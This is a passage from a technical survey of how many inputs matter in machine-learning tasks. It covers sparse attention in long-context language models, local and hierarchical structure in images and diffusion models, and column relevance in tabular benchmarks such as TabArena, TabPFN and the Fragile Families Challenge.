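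Different layers can also select different tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that each layer of DeepSeek's sparse attention separately scores all earlier tokens and selects from them. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests on V3.2 in which fewer layers selected tokens and the rest reused an existing selection. When one layer in eight made its own selection, the score on LongBench v2, a test of long-document tasks, fell by 0.4 points, within the margin of error. When one in 32 did, it fell by 29.8 points.

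This suggests that tokens useful in one layer can be the wrong ones for another. But a version in which only one layer in 32 chose tokens, and which was trained further by distillation, lost only 5.2 points on the same test. Much of the larger loss therefore came from selections that suited only the layer that made them, and a few selections trained for shared use might cover most of what these tasks need. All these losses are relative to V3.2's normal sparse attention, so they don't include any loss from making attention sparse.

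The whole context can also matter through the scoring component, which compares the current token with every earlier one. Changing an unselected token could cause the model to select it and alter the answer. Such a token is relevant even if the model rarely selects it, so the model is sparse on each input without being a junta.

However, fewer tokens reach the output in practice than could in principle. When V4.1-Flash resumes work on a long text, it has to rebuild the stored information for its windows of recent tokens. Across 20 stacked layers, these windows could carry information from 20 window lengths back, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that reprocessing just one window length causes a negligible loss. This result concerns only information carried through the windows, because the model can still reach distant text through its selected entries.

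### Counting over a long document

For some questions, nearly every part of a document matters. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions using long lists of short texts, such as reviews that are each either positive or negative. The model must label the texts itself and then answer a question about the whole list, such as how many texts have a given label or which label is most common. Other questions are about changes over time or particular users' texts.

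These questions differ in sensitivity. Changing the label of any one text always changes a count. With two labels, the most common one is a majority vote, which a single text can change only when the two labels are nearly tied. Neither answer depends on only a few texts, as a junta would. If the texts average 50 tokens, a list of 128K tokens holds about 2,500 of them, so a layer that selects 2,048 tokens can't read even one token from each. Earlier layers would first have to combine the evidence from several texts.

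Most models scored below 50% at 128K tokens, even though numerical answers could earn partial credit. An answer off by three, for example, earned 0.42 of a point. Bertsch and colleagues found that the models could label the short texts but had difficulty finding and combining the information. Scores also fell with length on transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, which had up to 1.3 million tokens and for which fans had counted the dice rolls and spells.

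The models the researchers tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than the best models of late 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The failures weren't limited to models with sparse attention, since DeepSeek released R1 before it introduced that method. R1 also gave no answer in 56% of the sampled attempts, apparently because it tried to label every text in writing and ran out of space.

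Bertsch and colleagues observe that most long-context tests can be answered from a small part of the text, with the rest as noise. A model that reads only selected tokens can do well on such tests because their designers made the answers depend on few tokens. Equal scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that sparse attention matches full attention at summarizing, counting or comparing across a whole document. None of these studies measures how common such whole-document tasks are in ordinary use.

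Like parity, counting can be done in small steps. A program can label one text at a time and keep a running total. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models do something similar when they have room to write out the labels. A higher reasoning effort setting improved GPT-5-nano's scores on short lists but made little difference on lists longer than about 64,000 tokens.

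## How local the structure of images is

A dog can be anywhere in a photograph, so recognising one isn't a junta on any small set of pixels. Suppose a classifier reads only 50 chosen pixels of a photograph that is 224 by 224 pixels. A dog that fills a 60 by 60 area covers about 7% of the picture, so on average only three or four of the 50 pixels fall on it, and their colours can't distinguish a dog from a brown cushion.

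A much larger fixed set of pixels can work. Neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same, so a classifier that reads every seventh pixel in each direction still gets a 32×32 picture, and people recognise most objects at that size. Those 1,024 pixels are 2% of the total, so the task is close to a junta in a weak sense. But 49 such grids work about equally well, and the dog can still be anywhere within each one.

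Even if many pixels matter, the structure can be local, either as a flat sum of evidence from small patches or as a hierarchy. Both require neighbouring pixels to be related in a way that distant pixels aren't.

### Shuffled pixels

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Local Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested the role of local structure by applying the same random reordering of pixel positions to every training and test image, which destroys the neighbourhoods. The shuffle loses no information. It only renames the inputs, so it also leaves the labelling rule's number of relevant variables, degree and total influence unchanged. If a network does worse on the shuffled images, it must have been relying on the arrangement of the pixels.

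They trained a deep convolutional network and a shallow, fully connected one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units. On CIFAR-10 objects, shuffling the pixels lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 86.2% to 57.4%, while the shallow network's went from 60.5% to 62.9%. Each of the shallow network's hidden units reads every pixel, so their order should make little difference to it. On ten types of scene, the convolutional network fell from 61.9% to 40.1%. When the task was to estimate an image's average colour, shuffling affected neither network.

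The convolutional network's advantage on objects therefore came from its use of neighbouring pixels, not just from its size or depth. In a later version of the paper, fully connected networks with as many parameters as the convolutional one did worse on normal images, but the gap closed when the pixels were fully shuffled. A convolutional network with only three layers and about 6,000 parameters roughly matched the much larger fully connected networks on normal images.

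Deza and colleagues divide visual tasks into three kinds:

- **Trivially local:** each pixel contributes separately, as in estimating the average colour.
- **Hierarchically local:** small groups of neighbours combine into larger ones, as in recognising objects and, to a lesser extent, scenes.
- **Global:** the task has no such hierarchy and needs feedback or repeated steps. Their examples are deciding whether a figure is connected and whether a point lies inside a closed curve.

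The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the names suggest. The later version calls colour estimation global because the average depends on every pixel. The inside-or-outside task is closely related to parity, since a point is inside if a line from it to the edge of the picture crosses the curve an odd number of times. Parity needs only two local summaries, so the task is difficult because the rule is hard to learn, not because it lacks hierarchy. Connectedness is a better example of a global task. The summary of a block of pixels has to record which points along the block's border are joined inside it, and that takes more information as the block grows.

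Shuffling can't distinguish a hierarchy from a flat sum of local evidence. It breaks up the small patches as well as the larger arrangement, so it would also hurt the accuracy of a classifier that only added up evidence from patches.

### Patches and sparse pixels in older classifiers

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a flat classifier. It computes the evidence for every class from each patch alone, then averages that evidence over all patches, regardless of their position. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the five highest-scoring classes.

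The classifier was right 80.5% of the time with patches of 17×17 pixels, and 87.6% with patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture. VGG-16, a standard network of the time that can combine evidence from the whole image, scored 90.1%. So a sum of local evidence achieved most of VGG-16's accuracy. The sum still uses every patch, so it has dense structure with short-range interactions and is not a junta.

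Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks also add up evidence by hiding patches one at a time and then all together. If a network computes a flat sum, the effects of hiding each patch add up to the effect of hiding them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger long-range interactions. That pattern fits a hierarchy better than a flat sum, although these networks also differed in other ways.

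The patches also showed that the classifier often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of it, because people usually photograph a tench while holding it up as a trophy.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, went further and looked for the fewest pixels that a trained network needs. Starting from a complete CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. One of their networks had an accuracy of 95.2% on complete images and 94.8% on these reduced images. Four people averaged 19.2% on such reduced images, compared with roughly 94% for people on complete images.

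The surviving pixels differed from image to image, so this is at most per-input sparsity. They also depended on the network, since a second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, had only 25.8% accuracy on images reduced to the first network's surviving pixels.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remnants. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on the remnants of test images, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical signals in the dataset. But the procedure keeps the pixels that best support the first network's prediction, which was based on the complete image and is right 95% of the time. A new network might learn to infer that prediction from the positions of the remaining pixels, even if their colours carried little information. Random selection avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5%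 of each image's pixels scored about 51%, or five times the rate of guessing, which is a safer estimate of how much information 51 pixels carry.

Even a sufficient set of pixels may reflect a shortcut in the dataset. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer often lay outside the object: the plate and table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda", the sky for "traffic light". Bamboo improves prediction in this collection because of where people photograph pandas, but it isn't relevant to whether a picture shows a panda. Painting it out wouldn't change the correct label, and a panda in a car park would have no bamboo around it. A small sufficient set therefore doesn't establish that recognising objects takes few pixels.

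Both studies used classifiers designed in the 2010s, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models need.

### Fine detail from a coarse picture

Some structure in photographs, such as the position of the two eyes in a face, is too large to fit in a small patch. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) asked in *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images* whether a small, coarse copy of the picture can hold this structure, leaving only local detail to fill in.

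Their method splits a picture into 2×2 blocks of pixels and describes each block by its average and three differences. If a block has brightness 9 and 9 in its top row and 1 and 1 in its bottom row, the average is 5, the rows lie 4 above and 4 below it, and the other two differences are zero. The method stores these four numbers, up to a change of scale, and they determine the block exactly. The averages form a picture half as wide and half as high, which the method splits again. Three rounds shrink a picture from 320×320 pixels to 40×40.

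The hypothesis is that, given the coarser picture, the probability of each difference depends only on nearby differences and nearby coarse pixels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove that this is true if and only if a network can compute the gradient of the log-probability from those neighbourhoods alone. Since a denoiser estimates this gradient, they could test the hypothesis by training denoisers restricted to such neighbourhoods.

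Reducing the multi-scale denoiser's view to 9×9 made almost no difference to its performance on faces of 160×160 pixels. At 5×5 it got worse, but only when there was little noise. Denoisers that worked on the plain pixels got considerably worse as their view shrank, especially under heavy noise. So faces in plain pixels have long-range structure that doesn't fit in small neighbourhoods, and the coarse copy captures most of it.

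A 9×9 view in the coarse picture and in each of the three sets of differences gives 4 × 81 = 324 inputs per step. That is about 300 times fewer than the 102,400 pixels of the largest pictures, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider this still too many to explain how a network learns from a realistic amount of data. The coarsest picture also needs a network that takes all 1,600 of its pixels as input. They tested only centred faces, and they expect more varied photographs to need a much larger network for the coarse picture.

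The result is about the pictures themselves, not their labels. It supports a hierarchy of scales, in which a pixel depends on distant parts of the picture only through averages over large blocks. It isn't evidence for a tree of parts, in which an ear is part of a head and a head is part of a dog.

### Why diffusion models look at small neighbourhoods

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step it estimates what every pixel would be without the noise, so researchers can test how large an area around a pixel the model must use to estimate it.

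The best possible estimate for a finite training set has a simple formula. If z is the noisy picture and σ² is the variance of the noise, each training picture x gets a weight

w(x) ∝ exp( −‖z − x‖² / (2σ²) )

and the estimate is the weighted average of the training pictures. As the noise falls, the picture closest to z takes almost all the weight. A model that learned this formula perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training pictures, and real diffusion models make new ones.

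Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the difference with a theory in which the weights for a pixel come from comparing only the patch around it with patches from the training pictures. In one version, those patches can come from any position. Pixels far apart can then follow different training pictures, and the result is a mosaic. For example, suppose the training set has only two pictures, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted formula can produce only those two. With 3×3 patches, the theory allows any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

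They gave the theory and trained convolutional networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. For the best-matching network on each of four collections of small images (digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces), the median r², a measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory's one adjustable quantity is the patch size at each stage, which they set by measuring the trained networks. The patch size began large and fell below about five pixels towards the end. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also found that the patch size that best matches trained denoisers shrinks as the noise falls.

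The match was worse for a network with attention layers, which can connect distant parts of a picture. Its median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, still higher than the 0.48 for the unrestricted formula. In many cases the network seemed to turn the theory's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object.

Another failure is common to the theory and the convolutional networks, which both produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, each part of the picture has to become a leg or background without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. So even these simple pictures of clothing have structure that small neighbourhoods don't capture.

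A good fit to convolutional networks is weak evidence about images, because these networks have locality built in. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks could use at most 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 picture at each step. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the data would produce the same behaviour without this restriction. They found that the best denoiser that can only take weighted sums of pixels was about as local as trained deep networks, even though its design gives no preference to neighbouring pixels.

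Correlations between pixels explain why. Suppose two pixels and the noise all have variance 1. If the pixels' correlation is 0.9, as for close neighbours, the best estimate of the first pixel puts a weight of 0.37 on its own noisy value and 0.28 on the other's. If the correlation is 0.1, as for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. When the noise variance drops to 0.01, even the close neighbour's weight falls to 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable. So correlations alone can make the denoiser rely on nearby pixels, and on a smaller neighbourhood as the noise falls.

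Lukoianov and colleagues also found very different patterns in specialised datasets, where distant pixels may vary together. A denoising formula based on the measured correlations matched a trained diffusion model better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches did. They conclude that the network's architecture mainly serves to capture locality already present in the data.

Later work favours this view but qualifies what "local" means. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) point out that diffusion models with different architectures often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, even when they learned from separate parts of one dataset. Architecture alone would hardly explain that. They also improved the earlier patch formulas, which count every pixel in a patch equally and ignore everything outside it. Letting the weights vary smoothly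 brought all three formulas they tested closer to a trained CIFAR-10 network, most of all at intermediate noise levels. The influence of other pixels therefore fades gradually with distance, so there is no definite number of relevant pixels to count.

Architecture still matters for classifiers. In a preliminary experiment, Deza and colleagues added a few random long-range connections to a convolutional network. Training strengthened these connections instead of removing them, so this network didn't find locality by itself.

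The explanation from correlations also does not show whether images have flat or hierarchical structure. It uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, and these correlations can exist without a hierarchy.

### Noise that changes the class

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, looked for the levels of the hierarchy in images. They added noise to a photograph, had a diffusion model remove it, and compared the new picture with the original. The new picture is nearly the same as the original after a little noise and unrelated to it after the maximum amount. If images are hierarchical, the new picture should differ from the original in a specific way at noise levels between these extremes.

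The prediction comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, whose data have a known tree of hidden symbols. An ideal denoiser infers each hidden symbol from the group of symbols below it. When there is little noise, a group is more informative than its individual members, so certainty grows with each step up the tree. Above a certain amount of noise, the groups are so ambiguous that certainty shrinks with each step instead. In a deep tree, a small increase in noise can therefore make the class at the top unrecoverable. The symbols at the bottom become unreliable only gradually, and some of them stay the same after the class has changed.

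Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, adding up to 1,000 steps of noise and then regenerating each image. They fed the original and regenerated images to a trained classifier and compared its internal activations in each layer. At about half of the noise steps, the similarity in the final layer fell sharply, which indicates a change of class. Similarity in the first layers, which respond to small, simple features, changed smoothly and was the highest of any layer beyond the transition. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and one car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

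A model without a hierarchy can produce part of this. In a Gaussian mixture, where each class is a single cloud of points, the denoised image also switches from one class to another around a characteristic noise level. Sclocchi and colleagues argue that such mixtures can't reproduce their other observations.

That argument may not cover every flat model. Suppose each picture is a faint class pattern plus an overall brightness that varies a lot. Some amount of noise will hide the pattern but not the brightness, so the class can change while the brightness survives. If the classifier's first layers respond to brightness, their responses will stay similar for a reason unrelated to levels. Ears and paws that survive are harder to explain this way, but those are individual examples, not a measurement.

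Later experiments measured which parts of a picture change together. In a hierarchy, replacing a high-level symbol changes everything beneath it, so the regions that change together should grow as the noise approaches the level at which the picture's class changes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports an experiment with 344 photographs and 128 regenerated versions of each. The class changed after about 60% to 70% of the noise steps. At that point, correlations between the changes extended across the whole picture and fell with distance as a power law. The total amount of correlated change, called the susceptibility, also peaked there. Favero found the predicted transition in language as well.

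*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that earlier theories of such transitions, which assumed data without a hierarchy, didn't include a growing susceptibility or a growing distance over which changes are correlated. A peak in susceptibility alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because a switch between two classes without one would also change distant parts of a picture together. How the correlation depends on distance is more informative. In a tree, nearby parts should change together more often than distant ones, whereas a switch between two fixed patterns needn't make the correlation fall with distance at all. But correlations in ordinary photographs already fall as a power law, with or without a tree. To isolate the effect of the hierarchy, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on artificial images that have no hierarchy but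 have the same pairwise correlations as photographs.

### Intrinsic dimension

Photographs could also be simple because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of quantities needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. It is 2 for the earlier example of a white disc on a black wall.

Counting neighbours gives an estimate of the number of dimensions. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^d, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by 2^d. That factor is 4 for the disc pictures, which have two dimensions, and about a million for a surface with 20 dimensions, which is as many points as a large dataset contains. Estimates of high dimensions must therefore use much smaller changes in distance, where irregularities in the data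 have more effect.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) checked its estimates of intrinsic dimension on pictures from image generators. A generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture, so the intrinsic dimension of its pictures is at most the length of the list. The researchers then trained classifiers on artificial and real datasets. The number of examples the classifiers needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension, while the number of pixels had little effect.

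A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply few relevant pixels, because a classifier can't ignore any region where the disc might be. The few quantities that describe the surface also differ from the linear combinations in a multi-index function. The disc's height and its distance from the left edge aren't weighted sums of pixels unless the disc stays the same size and brightness, and for real objects the relation between such quantities and the pixels is much more complicated.

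Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove that learning can remain hard even if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface with bounded curvature, meaning that it never bends too sharply. They extend earlier hardness results for functions of bits to data on such surfaces.

A long curve shows how this is possible. A cube with 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰, one for each setting of 100 bits. A smooth curve can pass through all of them, changing one bit at a time, without very sharp bends. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, but the labels at the corners can be any function of 100 bits, including ones that nobody can learn efficiently. A training set of a billion examples would cover almost none of the curve.

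The curve is a problem because it is so long. Kiani and colleagues show that learning becomes possible under additional assumptions about the surface's volume, which for a curve is its length. If the examples cover the surface closely enough, a learner can interpolate between nearby ones. The number of examples needed still grows quickly with the dimension d, since halving the typical gap between them takes about 2^d times as many. Interpolation also works only if nearby points usually have the same label, which is a condition on the task rather than on the images.

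## How many columns matter in benchmark tables

The idea of a junta fits tables better than text or photographs, because a column means the same thing in every row. A bank's income column always holds income, so a lending rule can depend on the same three columns for every applicant. The simplest way to test whether real tables work like this is to delete columns and see whether predictions get worse.

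### Removing and adding columns

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with tree-based models on 45 datasets. Tree-based models are built from decision trees, which apply a series of tests to single columns, such as whether income is above 30,000. The strongest tree-based models at the time were boosted trees, which ProxySPEX uses.

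They ran their column experiments on the classification datasets with numerical columns, using at most 10,000 training rows from each. They ranked the columns by importance to a random forest (an average of many trees) and removed the least important ones first. Removing up to half the columns had little effect on the accuracy of boosted trees.

The removed columns might still have been informative but redundant, so Grinsztajn and colleagues also trained boosted trees on only those columns. Accuracy was very low with the bottom 20% of columns and still quite low with the bottom half, so most of these columns carried little information, redundant or not. A column that is useful only in combination with a kept one would also look useless in this test, but removing it would have lowered accuracy in the earlier one.

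However, the 15 datasets have only 5 to 54 columns, with a median of 11, so removing half the columns from a typical table leaves five or six. A rule that depends on those five or six ignores some of its inputs, but k isn't much smaller than n. Whether a column is uninformative also depends on the number of rows. A column with a very weak effect may be useless to a model trained on 10,000 rows but useful to one trained on a million.

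Uninformative columns hurt the performance of ordinary neural networks more than that of tree-based models. When Grinsztajn and colleagues added columns of random noise, these networks fell further behind the trees, and when they removed the least important columns, the gap narrowed.

### Why rotation hurts trees

Rotating a table replaces its columns with the same number of weighted sums of them, chosen so that the distances between rows stay the same. No information is lost. Suppose a table has two columns on comparable scales, x1 and x2, and the label depends only on whether x1 is above zero. A tree needs one question to learn this. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new columns

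u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2

The rule is now "u + v is above zero". A tree that splits on u and v separately can only approximate this diagonal boundary with many small steps. In a table with 11 columns, a random rotation turns the same rule into a condition on a weighted sum of all 11.

An ordinary network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can learn the rotated rule as easily as the original. In the experiment, random rotations left the accuracy of such a network unchanged and lowered the accuracy of every other model. This reversed the ranking and put the networks ahead of the trees.

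This rotation invariance also explains why uninformative columns harm ordinary networks. A learner that treats all directions alike must learn from the examples which directions are the original columns before it can ignore the useless ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

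Rotation helps to separate juntas from multi-index functions. It doesn't change how many directions a function depends on, so if labels depended on a few arbitrary weighted sums, the rotated tables should have been no harder for trees than the originals. They were harder, which suggests that the original columns are special, but not that only a few of them matter. A credit score that gives points for passing a threshold in each of 11 columns uses all 11, and rotation would make it much harder for trees too. Rotation did less damage when Grinsztajn and colleagues first removed the less important half of the columns. This fits the idea that rotation mixes useless columns into useful ones, but mixing fewer columns should do less damage even if all of them are useful.

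### The ranking of methods since 2022

Boosted trees no longer lead on benchmark tables. In *TabArena*, a continuously updated comparison on 51 datasets, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when several tuned versions of each model were combined. Tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of other tables, have since moved well ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1,866 for its new model, against 1,474 for the best ordinary network and 1,404 for the best boosted trees. The ratings work as in chess, so the new model's 462-point lead over boosted trees corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons.

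The lead doesn't extend to every kind of table. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the broader benchmark BeyondArena, found that older methods still did best on very large tables and on tables whose test rows come from new groups, such as a hospital that isn't in the training data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie between the two kinds of method on clinical data.

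The new ranking doesn't undermine the column experiments, because their main findings concern the tables.

### Interactions between columns

A table may also be simple because its columns interact only in small groups. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is useful for testing this because its standard form allows only single-column effects and interactions between pairs:

score = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

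The functions can have almost any shape, and the second sum covers only selected pairs. If an EBM predicts as well as an unrestricted model, interactions among three or more columns add little, though many columns could still be relevant.

In the 2025 TabArena results, a tuned EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, scored 1,532. LightGBM therefore won about 80% of its comparisons with the EBM, but usually by a small margin. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% below the EBM's and 8.3% below LightGBM's. By these averages, the EBM's errors were roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's.

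*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) compares an EBM with MJBoost, a new model that also allows interactions among more than two columns. The errors are in each table's own units.

| Table | EBM error | MJBoost error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 1.931 | 1.311 | −32.1% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.4341 | 0.3307 | −23.8% |
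| California housing | 0.4625 | 0.4462 | −3.5% |
| Abalone | 2.135 | 2.075 | −2.8% |
| Power plant | 3.342 | 3.281 | −1.8% |
| Concrete | 4.116 | 4.121 | +0.1% |
| Diabetes | 54.57 | 54.68 | +0.2% |

The pairwise limit worsened results by less than 4% on five of the seven tables. The researchers used these tables while developing MJBoost, so the comparison may favour it.

The two large differences could arise even if less than a quarter or a third of the pattern involves three or more columns, because a small missing part can make up most of the error when labels contain little noise. The same paper includes an artificial function in which three-way interactions account for only 3% of the variance, and limiting MJBoost to pairs raised its error on this function about elevenfold, from 0.017 to 0.185. Other differences between the programs matter too, since the EBM also did worse than MJBoost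 on a function with no three-way interactions (0.048 against 0.018).

A few interactions between columns may be enough. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with four selected interactions beat XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on the paper's datasets. The selection method can choose interactions among more than two columns, so this result is better evidence that a few interactions are enough than that each needs only two columns.

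A single small decision tree would be a stricter test, because it limits the number of columns as well as their interactions. A tree that makes at most four tests on each row can use at most 15 columns in total, by the 2^d − 1 limit given earlier. None of the 16 models in the original TabArena is a single small tree, so its results can't show how much accuracy such a tree would lose.

### TabPFN's artificial training tables

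TabPFN offers a different kind of test because it predicts real tables after training on artificial ones. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million tables, each generated from its own random causal graph. The nodes of a causal graph stand for quantities, and its arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops.

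The program that generates TabPFN's training tables starts each one by drawing a random graph. For each row, it feeds random noise into the nodes that have no causes and passes the values along the arrows. Small neural networks, decision trees and other random functions transform the values, and each arrow adds more noise. The program then picks some nodes as columns and one as the target. TabPFN is trained to predict hidden target values from the rest of the table. Given a real table, it takes the labelled rows and the new ones together as input and predicts the missing targets without further training.

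The graphs are usually sparse. The program adds nodes one at a time, and in its standard method each new node links to one earlier node, so a graph with 20 nodes has 19 of 190 possible links. One of the program's settings can make graphs denser. Some tables combine several unconnected graphs, and columns from a graph that doesn't contain the target carry no information about the target.

Other developers use similar designs. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a competing model on artificial tables with up to 100 columns. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) lists settings for their generator that produce graphs with 2 to 32 nodes, about half of them with 8 or fewer, so the widest tables must take several columns from the same node. The generator in *SOMTab* (2026) limits how many direct causes a node can have, which is a limit on local arity.

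But many columns can be useful even when the graph is sparse. Suppose a patient's general health, which no column records, affects the target and 20 test results. Each test measures health with independent noise that has the same variance as health itself. Each test result has only one cause besides noise, yet the best prediction uses all 20. One test accounts for 50% of the variation in health, five account for 83%, and 20 account for 95%. TabPFN's training tables can contain this pattern, because the program leaves some nodes out of the table. The tables' structure is therefore closer to compositional sparsity, with some useless columns added, than to a junta.

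Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. With default settings, it beat all the older methods they compared it with, even after each of those had been tuned for four hours. On a scale where 1 is the best result on each classification dataset and 0 the worst, TabPFN averaged 0.939, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the older methods with default settings. TabPFN also did best on the datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had collected.

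*TabStruct* (2025) concludes from this success that random causal graphs reflect the structure of real tables. Qu and colleagues' work gives this view some support. Their model did substantially worse when they trained it on tables from an older generator, so the kind of artificial data matters. They also designed the new generator mostly without experimental feedback, so its success probably doesn't come from fitting it to the benchmarks.

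Tests with uninformative columns provide further support. *TabPFN* (2022) reported that the first version of the model lost accuracy when such columns were added, and suggested including more of them in the training tables. The 2025 version, whose training tables include columns unrelated to the target, was very robust to them. Its architecture had also changed, so the training tables may not fully explain the improvement.

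The training may be useful for reasons other than sparsity, because the generators also vary the functions, the noise and the relations between columns. The model also takes the labelled rows of each new table as input, so it can learn to use many columns in one table and few in another. A more direct test of sparsity would be to train one copy of the model on tables from sparse graphs and another on tables from dense graphs, keep everything else the same, and compare them on real data.

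Developers also design the artificial tables to resemble real ones. Prior Labs adjusted its generator for TabPFN-3.5 to make tables with many columns more realistic. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a generator that discards tables from which a test model can't learn anything. The models' success therefore partly reflects what their developers already knew about useful tables.

### Four predictors against thousands

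The Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers far more columns than a typical benchmark does. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, in which teams predicted six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data contained 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, mostly from the child's birth to age nine. Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for others.

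The organisers scored the 160 valid entries by R², here the share of the variation between families that an entry predicted. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

A simple regression with four predictors did almost as well and beat many of the entries. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, recorded when the child was nine.

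Most of the variation in the outcome may depend on things that no column records, such as an illness at 14 or a good teacher, which would explain why none of the predictions were accurate. Four variables could still be nearly as good as thousands if the other 12,938 add little information to the first four. The best predictor from these data would then be close to a junta, even though the outcome depends on many other things.

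The other explanation is that thousands of variables contain information, but too little in each for the teams to find. If 1,000 of them each independently accounted for 0.03% of the variation in grades, or 30% together, each would have a correlation of about 0.017 with grades. With about 2,100 training families, a useless variable typically shows a correlation of about 0.022 by chance. The 1,000 useful variables would be very hard to tell from the other 11,942, and a model that included all 12,942 would pick up a lot of noise.

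We can't tell from the entries which explanation is right. Even the two most different entries for an outcome were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and the teams made their largest errors on the same families. Both would happen whether the missing information wasn't in the data or was there but no method could extract it from so few families. Economists and geneticists have tested more directly for many weak effects.

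The fourth predictor also makes the task look simpler than it is. A child's grades at age nine reflect schooling, health, family life and many other influences, so one column can summarise the effects of hundreds of variables.

### Columns that people had already chosen

Someone chose each column in a benchmark table, usually because they expected it to be useful. Leaving out useless columns makes a larger share of the remaining ones relevant. But people also condense many facts into a few columns, as when a credit score replaces years of payment records, so a small number of columns is enough.

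Benchmark designers then choose among the tables. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of 1,053 datasets, and *Beyond IID* kept 142 of 1,128. Many of the rejected datasets were duplicates or didn't come from a real prediction task, but some selection rules affect the structure directly. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded three kinds of table that matter here:

- Tables with more than one column for every ten rows. The Fragile Families data have about three columns per family, or 30 times the limit.
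- Tables on which a linear model did nearly as well as more flexible ones. This removes tasks in which many columns simply add up.
- Tables whose target is an exact function of the columns, as in chess and poker. Most juntas that theorists study are also exact functions.

One reply is that tables used in practice normally contain columns someone has already chosen, so benchmark tables should too. The removal experiments also found many uninformative columns despite this selection. This is a good answer if the claim is only that everyday tables contain columns a model can ignore.

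The removal experiment doesn't help with the harder problem in junta research, which is to find a few relevant inputs among a very large number. There are only 462 ways to choose five columns from a table of 11, so a computer can try them all. There are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose five of the 12,942 variables in the Fragile Families data. Repeating the experiment on the BeyondArena tables with more than 100 columns would be a more relevant test.

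## Economic and genetic data, where many variables each matter a little

### The bet on sparsity

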